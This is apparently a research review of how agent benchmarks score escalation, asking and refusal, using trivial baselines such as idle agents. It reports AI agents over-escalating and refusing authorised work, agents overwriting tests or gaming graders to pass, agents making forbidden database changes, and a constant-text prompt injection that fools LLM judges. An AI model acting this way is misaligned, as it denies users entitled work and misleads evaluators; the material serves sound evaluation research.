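The system escalated every action, so it made no false approvals. Escalation was correct for 840 of the 2,304 actions, acting for 672 and holding for 792. The system's accuracy was therefore 36%, the highest that any policy giving the same answer every time could reach on this test, and its balanced accuracy was one third. A script that always held would have had an accuracy of 34%, also with no false approvals.

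The decision rule probably explains much of this. It escalated whenever a relevant comparison looked ambiguous or the classifier's confidence was below 0.70. The classifier was weak, and weak classifiers are rarely confident, so such a rule sends nearly everything to review. Nguy leaves the cause open but rules out a shortage of policies as the cause, because giving the classifier every policy changed no decisions.

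### What an escalation costs

A designer needs a price for each kind of mistake to say how bad this is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use two prices. A wrong action costs *c_w*, and an escalation costs *c_l* in human labour, whether or not the agent would have been right. Correct actions cost nothing. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. Escalating is cheaper when

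*c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*

With *R* = *c_w*/*c_l*, this becomes

*p* < 1 − 1/*R*

At *R* = 4, the agent should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 75%. At *R* = 10, the threshold is 90%.

In the study, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right 78% of the time on average. If an escalation costs 1 and a wrong action costs *R*, acting on every case at that accuracy costs an average of 0.22 × *R* per case. That is 0.88 at *R* = 4, which is less than the cost of always escalating, and 2.2 at *R* = 10, which is more than twice that cost. The two policies tie at an *R* of about 4.5, so which constant policy is the stronger baseline depends on the cost ratio the designer chooses.

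An agent with judgement can beat both. Suppose a help-desk agent is right on 96% of easy tickets and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is again 78%. If it can tell which tickets are hard, it can apply the rule to each kind separately.

| *R* | Always act | Always escalate | Follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
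| 4.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 6.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When *R* is below 2.5, the best policy is to act on everything, and when it is above 25, the best policy is to escalate everything. In both ranges, even an agent that judges its own ability perfectly can't beat a constant policy. Judgement helps most when the two constant policies tie, at *R* = 1/(1 − accuracy), and this holds for any mix of easy and hard cases. A designer who wants to tell agents apart could aim for that ratio, although it differs between agents.

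DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models escalate a decision if nobody tells them the costs. The models made yes/no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose whether to implement the prediction or escalate. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Under the cost rule, those thresholds are right for an *R* of about 2 and about 11. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, which no cost ratio can justify. If the fitted line holds, these two models would usually escalate even a prediction that was certain to be right.

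The rule also requires the agent to know its own chance of being right. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, inferred from how often it escalated without a hint, was 80%, close to the true 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments.

### Reviewers who are wrong or busy

The cost rule assumes that escalating a case always settles it correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption in a model of a small AI system that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger system is right with probability *q*, escalating costs *c_l* + (1 − *q*) × *c_w*, and the threshold for a finished answer falls from 1 − 1/*R* to *q* − 1/*R*. A small system that always escalates can't be more accurate than the stronger one.

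The help-desk figures change considerably if the human reviewer is right on 90% of tickets of either kind. At *R* = 10, the average loss per ticket is now 2.0 for always escalating, only slightly below the 2.2 for always acting, and 1.2 for escalating only the hard tickets. No value of *R* justifies escalating the easy tickets, because the agent is right on 96% of them and the reviewer on only 90%. Giving full marks for an escalation without checking what the reviewer does with it amounts to assuming that *q* is 1.

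A reviewer's time is also more valuable when other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search existing records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

Suppose five agents each lack one fact and have no other work, and the person is available half the time. If all five ask, the answers take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 periods on average, a total of 30. If three of the facts are in the records and each takes one search to find, those three agents finish after one period and the other two wait 2 and 4 periods for answers, a total of 9. The total delay is more than three times as long when every agent asks. A test with one agent and an instant reply would not show this difference.

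Wang and colleagues propose a policy for when to ask, based on estimates of how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. They also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it loses little time while it waits. An agent that asks many questions early therefore doesn't necessarily lack judgement.

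### Scoring the questions

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's questions directly. HiL-Bench has 300 software and database tasks. In each one, annotators removed or made unclear three to five pieces of necessary information, called blockers. The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies the missing information only if the question targets a particular blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

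Before accepting a task, the team checked that reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without the question tool, and that at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the information. These checks cover part of a discrimination test, since they show that models fail if they never ask and that the tasks are solvable.

The pass rate doesn't count questions, so it doesn't penalize an agent for asking constantly. The benchmark therefore also reports Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers cleared). An agent that asks 30 questions to clear three blockers has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.10 × 1 / 1.10, or 0.18.

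| Agent | Tasks solved within three attempts | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 15% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
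| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| *30 questions for 3 blockers* | not run | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Every model did much worse when information was missing. With full information, the four models tested both ways solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. When they had to ask for the missing information, they solved 5–39% and 1–9%, respectively.

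MiniMax-M2.5 and the agent that asks 30 questions have almost the same Ask-F1, but MiniMax left 88% of the blockers in place, while the other agent would clear them all and might then finish the job. Whether they deserve the same score depends on how heavily questions should be penalized, which Ask-F1 fixes implicitly. If each answer took a minute and a wrong patch wasted a day, asking 30 questions would be well worth it. The measured results show a similar mismatch between Ask-F1 and task success, with GLM-5.1 solving more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 despite a lower Ask-F1.

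The printed formula has a loophole, because repeats of a relevant question also count as relevant. If the 30-question agent asked each of its three successful questions nine more times, its precision would rise to 30/57 and its Ask-F1 to 0.69. Counting only the first hit on each blocker would fix this. Trinh and colleagues already do so in their training reward, which gives 0.3 for each new hit, subtracts 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adds the share of blockers found. The 30-question agent would earn 0.9 − 2.7 + 1 = −0.8, below the 0 for never asking. A Qwen3 32B model trained on this reward improved in both Ask-F1 and tasks solved.

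Asking everything at the start doesn't work well either. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared 61% of the blockers when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it had only the database questions and the question tool. However, every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so the right number of questions is never zero. The benchmark would be stronger with control cases like those in *SciResearch-Eval*.

### Asking for permission

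An agent may know everything it needs and still have to ask whether it is allowed to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios, each pairing a user's instruction with a proposed action, such as deleting a file. The model must act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and a majority agreed on 149 of them: 69 act, 71 ask, 8 request and 1 refuse.

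The test also contains 48 matched pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo the deletion. It measures the share of pairs in which the decision changes in the intended direction. A constant policy scores zero because it gives the same answer to both scenarios in every pair.

The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the two error rates that Pochampally reports for each model, with asking, requesting and refusing grouped as one class, "don't act".

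| Policy | Agreement with annotators | Balanced accuracy, act or not | Pairs with the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 75% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 76% | 50% |
| *Keyword rule* | 69.1% | not reported | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 72% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58% | 56% |
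| *Always ask* | 47.7% | 50% | 0% |
| *Always act* | 46.3% | 50% | 0% |
| *Always refuse* | 0.7% | 50% | 0% |

All ten models beat the constant policies, though GPT-OSS-20B beats them by only three points of agreement. The keyword rule, which looks for phrases that suggest missing information and words that suggest risk, agrees with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it has an unfair advantage, but its result shows that a score near 70% doesn't require much understanding.

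The share of pairs in which a model changes its decision exposes constant policies, but it is a poor way to rank models because a changed decision can still be wrong. Every model became far less willing to take a proposed action when the user had not requested it, yet a majority of annotators still wanted the agent to act in 8 of the 12 such scenarios.

A model that often chooses to ask in a questionnaire may rarely ask when carrying out a task. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask in 47.5% of its judgements on these scenarios but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. All ten models asked less when they had to act. Designers should therefore measure over-asking while the agent carries out tasks.

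In three side studies where a written rule determined the right answer, three models achieved a balanced accuracy of at least 97%, compared with 50% for either constant policy. So most of the difficulty in the main test seems to come from ambiguous permission.

### Separate scores for each kind of harm

Another option is to keep the scores separate. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studies software that decides whether a simulated attack on a website has found a real weakness. The software can confirm the finding, decline it or escalate it to an analyst, but someone who controls the website's responses can forge evidence of a weakness that doesn't exist.

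Each policy gets four scores. Robustness is the share of forged findings it doesn't confirm, and confirmed sensitivity is the share of real findings it confirms. Total recall is the share of real findings it either confirms or escalates, and attention efficiency is the share of forged findings it doesn't escalate. One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on all four and higher on at least one.

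The paper gives the results for its own three policies, and those for the constant policies follow from the definitions.

| Policy | Robustness | Confirmed sensitivity | Total recall | Attention efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always confirm* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original rule | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Always decline* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardened rule, no escalation | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| *Always escalate* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
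| Hardened rule with escalation | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.03 |

Each constant policy loses to the policy listed below it. This comparison doesn't require averaging the measures, so a perfect robustness score can't make up for a useless policy. But dominance ignores the size of the margins. The original rule beats always confirming by 0.03 on one measure, even though an attacker can fool the rule with three characters.

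The hardened rule with escalation is much better than always escalating, but the table hardly shows this because attention efficiency counts only forged findings. The rule escalates 97% of those and none of the ordinary negative findings, whereas always escalating would send an analyst every finding of both kinds. A fifth measure for ordinary negatives would give the hardened rule 1 and always escalating 0.

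### Always refusing

Always refusing scores 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests. Adding an equal number of harmless requests lowers that score to 50%, but a script that refuses whatever sounds dangerous can still do well if the harmful requests all sound dangerous and the harmless ones don't. The designer also needs to include authorised actions that look risky and unauthorised ones that look safe.

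Suppose a test has 200 actions, 50 for each combination of authorised or unauthorised and risky-looking or innocent-looking. Always refusing is right on the 100 unauthorised actions. Refusing only what looks risky is also right on 100 actions, because looks and authorisation are unrelated in this set. If the test scored only the unauthorised actions, always refusing would get 100% and refusing based on looks would get 50%.

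Pochampally describes AgentBoundary, a benchmark that varies both how risky an action looks and whether it is authorised. Models tested on it blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. On another benchmark, SteerBench-Work, models wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

DelegationBench includes six small sets that vary wording and consequences independently. In one set, the action is to "permanently delete" or "remove" either a disposable cache file or someone's thesis. Averaged over the ten models, serious consequences lowered the rate of acting by 94 points in the set about code changes but by only 1 point in the set about sending email. Risky wording changed the rate by between 1 and 10 points.

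The table for DelegationBench also shows why refusing and asking need separate labels. When the only classes are "act" and "don't act", always refusing ties with always asking on balanced accuracy. With all four labels, always refusing agrees with the annotators on 1 scenario in 149. But the labels overlap in practice. When two AI models read the reasons for 146 refusals in the study, both judged that 41 were really about missing permission.

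### When blanket escalation is right

If mistakes are serious enough, a competent agent should escalate everything, and a benchmark should not penalise it for doing so. Nguy accepts that escalating everything can be appropriate when every action is uncertain and review is free. The synthetic test met neither condition, since it included actions the system should have allowed or stopped by itself.

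In a more debatable case, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also asked six models to predict whom people would want a self-driving car to save in a crash. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas, which the paper calls appropriate because the questions have no objectively correct answer. The paper's own cost rule supports escalation less clearly. With a hint, the models predicted the recorded human choice 61% to 70% of the time. That is too low to act on at *R* = 4, but at *R* = 2 the threshold is 50% and the rule favours acting. The better defence of escalation is that lives are at stake, which makes *R* very large. One could also argue that such choices belong to people however well a machine predicts them. In that case, acting without permission is a harm in itself, and the rule needs a separate penalty for it.

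An agent may also ask a lot because the environment is faulty. In another of Pochampally's studies, models followed a standing policy correctly in 99.7% of cases that required asking but in only 73.5% of cases that allowed them to act. Most of this apparent overcaution came from three of the twelve task templates, which told the model to send a message without showing it the text. Without those three, the figures were 97.3% and 95.3%. A designer should rule out such faults before penalising questions.

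A benchmark can treat constant escalation as wrong only if it specifies the cost of a wrong answer relative to an escalation, how often the reviewer is right, and how many cases the reviewer can handle. The agent should get this information as well as the reader, because otherwise it has to guess what the designer had in mind. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, the share of its decisions that matched the cost rule rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B went from 62% to 64%, and reached 79% only with extended reasoning.

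An agent that is given the costs still has to estimate how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read an accuracy figure from the prompt and work out which choice had the lower expected cost, which it did almost perfectly at ratios from 2 to 50. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at *R* = 4 it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

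Costs vary between users, so a benchmark should also publish each agent's escalation rate and its rate of wrong actions, both as shares of all cases. If the reviewer is always right, the cost per case is the escalation rate plus *R* times the rate of wrong actions. Suppose one agent escalates 50% of tickets and gets 2% wrong, while another escalates 20% and gets 8% wrong. The second agent has the lower cost when *R* is below 5, and the first does when *R* is above 5. Always escalating costs 1 per case whatever the value of *R*, so it has the lowest cost of the three only when *R* is above 25.

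## Audits of released benchmarks: what doing nothing has scored

In 2025, one team examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that none of their designers had published the score of an agent that does nothing, even though running one takes minutes. On one of the ten, a do-nothing agent scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues started their audit with 78 benchmarks that had won conference awards or that eight AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025. They listed 17 that test agents and assessed ten with public code: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld.

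The checklist has three parts. The first covers task validity, including whether the agent can access the answers and whether an automatic solver exists. The second covers outcome validity, and its items depend on the kind of grader. For example, if the grader compares final states, the target has to be complex enough that a trivial change won't match it. The third covers what the designers report. A benchmark earns a point for each item it meets. The team also ran experiments to confirm suspected faults and measure their effects.

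Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The new faults changed scores by very different amounts, and some lowered them.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Some tasks pass if nothing changes | An idle agent passes 38% of airline and 6% of retail tasks |
| τ-bench | Some tasks only require a short piece of database text | An agent that prints the whole database passes 40% and 9.6% |
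| WebArena | Loose text matching and a lenient judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low on browser tasks |

Two of the reporting items concern baselines. A benchmark meets R.12 if it reports results from something other than an AI, such as human experts, and R.13 if it reports results from a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The team judged that six of the ten benchmarks met R.12, all with human results. It judged that only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, met R.13, because its designers had reported a search engine's results. But a search engine uses the question, so it is closer to a weak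 heuristic than to a degenerate strategy.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a sample report for BIRD, which tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries, as an example of good reporting. It includes scores of 92.96% for a human expert and 0% for a do-nothing agent. The do-nothing score is as useful as the human one because it shows that BIRD, unlike τ-bench, doesn't reward agents for doing nothing.

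The team also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, its own test of attacks on web applications. In trial runs, agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack, in which they had to make a website contact a forbidden server. They could contact the server directly, because it accepted connections from the agents' own network. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%. A second fault had inflated scores by 32.5 points. The grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query.

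The team chose ten popular, open benchmarks to cover a range of skills, so "seven in ten" is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The checklist scores involve some judgement. The main text criticises WebArena for not validating its language-model judge, but the detailed assessment gives it the point for doing so. WebArena loses a point for the do-nothing fault on an item about implementation, while τ-bench keeps its point on the same item. The measured scores of the trivial agents don't depend on any of this.

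### How an empty reply passes τ-bench

τ-bench gives an agent a customer to talk to, a set of rules and a database it can change. An idle agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in these steps:

1. The customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket.
2. A good agent would look up the booking, find that the rules don't allow the change, and refuse. The answer key therefore contains no action that changes the database.
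3. The grader compares the agent's final database with the one that the key's actions would produce. Since the key changes nothing, an untouched database matches.
4. The grader then checks that the agent's replies contain every piece of text the key requires. For these tasks the key requires none, so the agent can't fail.

No step checks whether the agent looked anything up, knew the rule or answered the customer. Requests like this make up 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so doing nothing scores 38% on that set. They are much rarer in the retail tasks, where doing nothing scores 6%. The agent that prints the database passes the same tasks plus one more airline task, because the printout contains the required text.

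The GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the 50 airline tasks, while the idle agent failed 31 of them and so scored 38%. An agent could therefore score 35% without any skill at booking flights. These scores don't show that GPT-4o is worse than an agent that does nothing, because a score of 35% on 50 tasks has a standard error of nearly 7 points. GPT-4o may well have completed some of the 31 tasks that the idle agent failed.

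Princeton's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, has 26 entries, and 13 of them score below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. The highest score is 56%. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 cost $140 and scored 32%. The leaderboard has no row for doing nothing, so a reader can't tell from the page which entries fall below that baseline.

DeepSeek R1 scored 10%, far below the idle agent's 38%, in the software that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) calls its generalist agent. It passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes. An agent can fail one of those 19 only by changing the database when the rules forbid it, unless the software also counted crashed runs as failures. The same model scored 36% with τ-bench's own tool-calling software. If the results had included a do-nothing row, readers could have seen that the 10% score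 needed investigating.

The idle agent compares even better on measures of reliability, because it scores 38% however many times in a row it has to pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) reports results for ten pairings of an agent with a simulated customer, on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Only one pairing scores below 38% on a single attempt, but six do when the agent has to pass three times. The comparison is approximate, because the idle agent may not score exactly 38% on the corrected tasks.

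### Subtracting 38 points, and better repairs

The simplest correction would be to subtract 38 from every airline score. Four invented agents show why that doesn't work.

| Agent | Impossible requests handled (of 19) | Possible requests handled (of 31) | Score | Score minus 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Grants everything | 0 | 19 | 38% | 0 |
| Eager | 5 | 27 | 64% | 26 |
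| Careful | 17 | 15 | 64% | 26 |

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the agents, so the idle agent still ties with one that completes most ordinary requests and breaks the rules whenever a customer asks it to. Subtraction also assumes that every agent passed the 19 impossible tasks by default, but the eager agent failed 14 of them, and the careful agent may have passed its 17 by reading the rules. Half of the Princeton leaderboard would fall below zero, and a perfect agent would score 62. Converting to a skill score would restore the top of the scale to 100 but wouldn't fix the other problems.

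Dropping the 19 tasks is worse, because the eager agent would then score 87% and the careful one 48%, and nothing in the test would penalise a forbidden refund.

Reporting the two kinds of task separately takes no extra work and shows the difference between the agents. The eager agent handles 26% of impossible requests and 87% of possible ones, while the careful agent handles 89% of impossible requests and 48% of possible ones. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies a version of this to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It sorts episodes into four outcomes, by whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether the agent makes one. In runs without added safeguards, two GPT-4.1 models made a change that the key ruled out in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. An overall pass rate would count those forbidden changes together with requests that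 the agent failed to complete.

An idle agent still gets 100% on one of the two classes, though, and 50% if someone averages them.

Pairing is a stricter method, in which the designer gives every impossible request a twin where the same customer says the same words but holds a refundable ticket. The agent earns the point only if it refuses the first request and completes the second. An idle agent scores zero, and so does any fixed rule that ignores the type of ticket. An agent that ignores the ticket and refuses at random with probability *r* passes at most *r*(1 − *r*) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%. Requiring both answers to be right also avoids a problem in DelegationBench, which used matched pairs but gave credit for changing the decision even if the new one was wrong.

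Using pairs requires 19 more tasks, and the result is noisy. With 19 pairs, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

The designer can also stop the idle agent by requiring a reason code with each refusal, as Bathla's shop environment does, or by checking the log to see whether the agent opened the booking. A script that does slightly more can still pass either check. Suppose it opens every booking and then refuses, always giving the most common reason. If that reason is right for 8 of the 19 impossible requests, the script would pass both checks on those 8.

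| Score | Idle agent | Script that looks up, then refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 38% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 50% |
| Agent must also open the booking | 0% | 38% |
| Agent must also give the right reason | 0% | 16% |
| Both twins must be right | 0% | 0% |

Of these repairs, pairing best measures whether an agent can tell the two situations apart, but benchmarks should also report results for each kind of task separately. A reason code is still useful because a customer who gets no reply has not received good service, even if the database is correct. τ-bench can check an agent's actions and what it communicates, but Keren and colleagues note that the main score leaves these checks out for most tasks.

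### Later versions of τ-bench

Several teams have revised the tasks since 2025, mostly to fix errors in the answer keys. These revisions don't necessarily change an idle agent's score, and some corrections could raise it.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes how two releases of τ²-bench score their tasks. In the October 2025 release, airline and retail tasks still pass if the database matches and the required text is present. The March 2026 release adds a check to 112 retail tasks, in which a language model judges statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements to judge. This check could catch a silent agent, which originally scored 6% on retail tasks, but airline scoring is unchanged, and there a silent agent originally scored 38%.

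Im's results show that many airline tasks in τ²-bench still call for no change. In 150 runs without safeguards, three for each of the 50 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini made 31 forbidden changes, so at least 11 tasks must call for no change. An agent that does nothing would pass every one of these that doesn't also require some text. If none of them require text, it would score at least 22%.

Princeton's cleaned-up subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. The maintainers dropped tasks with wrong answer keys, answer keys that contradict the airline's rules, ambiguous instructions, or past dates that make the request impossible. They don't list passing without any action as a reason for removal, and the page gives no score for doing nothing. An idle agent passes 19 of the original tasks, so its score on the subset could range from 0, if all 19 were dropped, to 73% (19 of 26),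 if none were.

The 13 agents tested on the cleaned subset score between 32.1% and 83.1%, and only four score above 73%. An idle agent's true score is probably well below 73%, but it isn't obvious whether cleaning raised or lowered it. One reason for dropping a task was that its answer key cancelled a flight that the rules don't allow to be cancelled. An idle agent fails such a task, so removing it raises the idle agent's percentage.

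*τ-bench Verified* corrects the tasks instead. Keren and colleagues compared it with τ²-bench and counted an original task as invalid if its correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instructions. By that criterion, 8 of the 50 airline tasks were invalid. If the corrections changed an idle agent's results only on those eight, its score moved by at most 16 percentage points in either direction.

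Keren and colleagues also generate tasks automatically, and they define a valid task as one that software can check and an agent can solve. These requirements are sensible but insufficient, because a task that is already complete when the agent starts meets both. In their tests, an agent given partial hints must solve each new task, which shows that the task is possible but not that it requires any work.

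For graders of this type, a designer doesn't need to run an agent to find the tasks that doing nothing would pass. These are the tasks whose target database equals the starting one and whose list of required text is empty.

Other projects have adopted the score unchanged. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, includes 50 airline cases and keeps the τ² scoring so that results are comparable. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's rules, but its judgement doesn't count towards the score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's comparison of databases as capturing whether the agent understood the task, but the comparison doesn't capture this for the 19 impossible requests in the original benchmark.

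*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses two language models to rate the 50 airline tasks of the later τ³-bench, which fixes earlier faults. The models' ratings average 0.38 and 0.60 rule violations per task in what customers ask for, so forbidden requests are still common. The expected behaviour usually specifies only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. Anyone who wants to grade explanations would first have to specify what a good one contains.

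Their framework also treats a benchmark as better when it has more violations per task and when those violations cover more of the rules. They argue that almost any ordinary request touches most of the rules, so only violations distinguish a thorough benchmark from a thin one. That is a reasonable measure of coverage, but a designer who maximised it without adding permitted requests would produce a benchmark where refusing everything scores very well. Doing nothing would also score very well if the grader checked only the database.

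### Constant texts and lenient judges

A language-model judge can reward an empty or irrelevant answer for a different reason: the text of the answer can mislead it. In the best-known demonstration, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* in 2024 gave the same reply to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0 and achieved a win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%. On that benchmark, a judge picks the better of two answers to each of 805 instructions, one from the model under test and one from a reference model. Versions of the reply scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.96.

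Ordinary persuasive texts, such as a claim that the response is accurate, relevant and complete, had a win rate below 1% with GPT-4 as the judge. A text that imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt had a win rate of 76.8%. It contains an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. When comparing two identical blanks, the judge tends to choose the first, and the text labels the blanks so that this choice counts as a win.

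The researchers reached 86.5% by adding a string of characters at the start and improving it by random search, using the judge's responses to a few public instructions. They didn't use AlpacaEval's own instructions, so keeping them private would not have stopped the attack.

A designer who had tested only the persuasive texts would have correctly concluded that simple constant answers fail on AlpacaEval. The 86.5% came from an attack on the judge, so it is little guide to what a low-effort or incapable model would score by accident. It matters a great deal if someone trains a model against such a judge, because training also searches for text that the judge scores highly.

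Judges sometimes accept an empty answer even when nobody has optimised it to pass. WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, has tasks whose right answer is "N/A", and its judge accepted empty answers on them. Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the benchmark. The judge also accepted a wrong answer to a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, and the judge accepted 45 minutes plus 8, which is 53.

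In a customer-service test, the equivalent of an empty answer is a polite conversation that achieves nothing. Im traced two τ²-bench retail episodes in which a safety check wrongly rejected a legitimate request. The software ended one conversation and the agent gave up in the other, so neither customer got the change they were entitled to. τ²-bench's grader marked both episodes as failures, but a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcripts passed them.

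Across the 2,160 episodes Im ran, the judge passed 92.3% of those that the benchmark's grader failed. To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. The table gives the estimated share of all episodes on which each evaluator agrees with the hand labels. The last row is a constant evaluator, which passes every episode.

| Evaluator | Was the request handled correctly? | Did the agent follow the rules? | Was the decision to change the database right? |
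|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's grader | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Rule: was a change expected, and was one made? | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| Judge with the rules | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Judge without the rules | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| *Always pass* | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

The judge without the rules agreed with people on whether the agent had handled the request only 1.6 points more often than a script that passes every episode. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but this consistency doesn't reveal the problem, because the script would be 100% consistent.

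When judging whether the rules were followed, none of the four evaluators did better than always answering "pass". That comparison is weaker evidence, because the two annotators often disagreed on this question and one of them was the study's author.

Using a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped only partly. Without the airline's or shop's rules, it agreed with people on 73.7% of episodes about whether the agent had handled the request, but it still passed 6 of the 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When Im gave it the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered entirely correct. Its agreement with people fell to 58.0%, as it had moved most of the way from passing every episode to failing every episode.

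If a benchmark requires a free-text explanation but its judge passes nearly everything, an idle agent could score 38% again by submitting a canned apology. Before using a judge for explanations, a designer should test it on every task with both the apology and an empty reply.

### Scenes that succeed before the robot acts

Doing nothing can also succeed when a task starts too close to its goal. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (Kshirsagar and Rypkema, 2026) tested control policies for a simulated robot that has 15 seconds to pick up a box and put it in a circle on a table. The software generates 200 scenes with the box in different places. In five of them, the box starts directly above the circle, and the software records a success after about 0.3 seconds, while both of the robot's arms are still.

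A policy that does nothing would therefore score 2.5%. That matters because the policies in this study were weak, having learned from only about a hundred demonstrations. The best one succeeded in 11.8% of the scenes where doing nothing fails. Another would have scored 5% on all 200 scenes, but half of its successes would have been in scenes where doing nothing also succeeds.

The free scenes would also have obscured the main finding. Policies that plan several movements at once never succeeded in 780 attempts, while all three policies trained by simple imitation to plan one movement at a time succeeded at least occasionally. With the free scenes included, every failing policy would have scored 2.5%. This artefact is larger than the statistical uncertainty, because the 95% confidence interval for no successes in 195 scenes goes up to only 1.9%.

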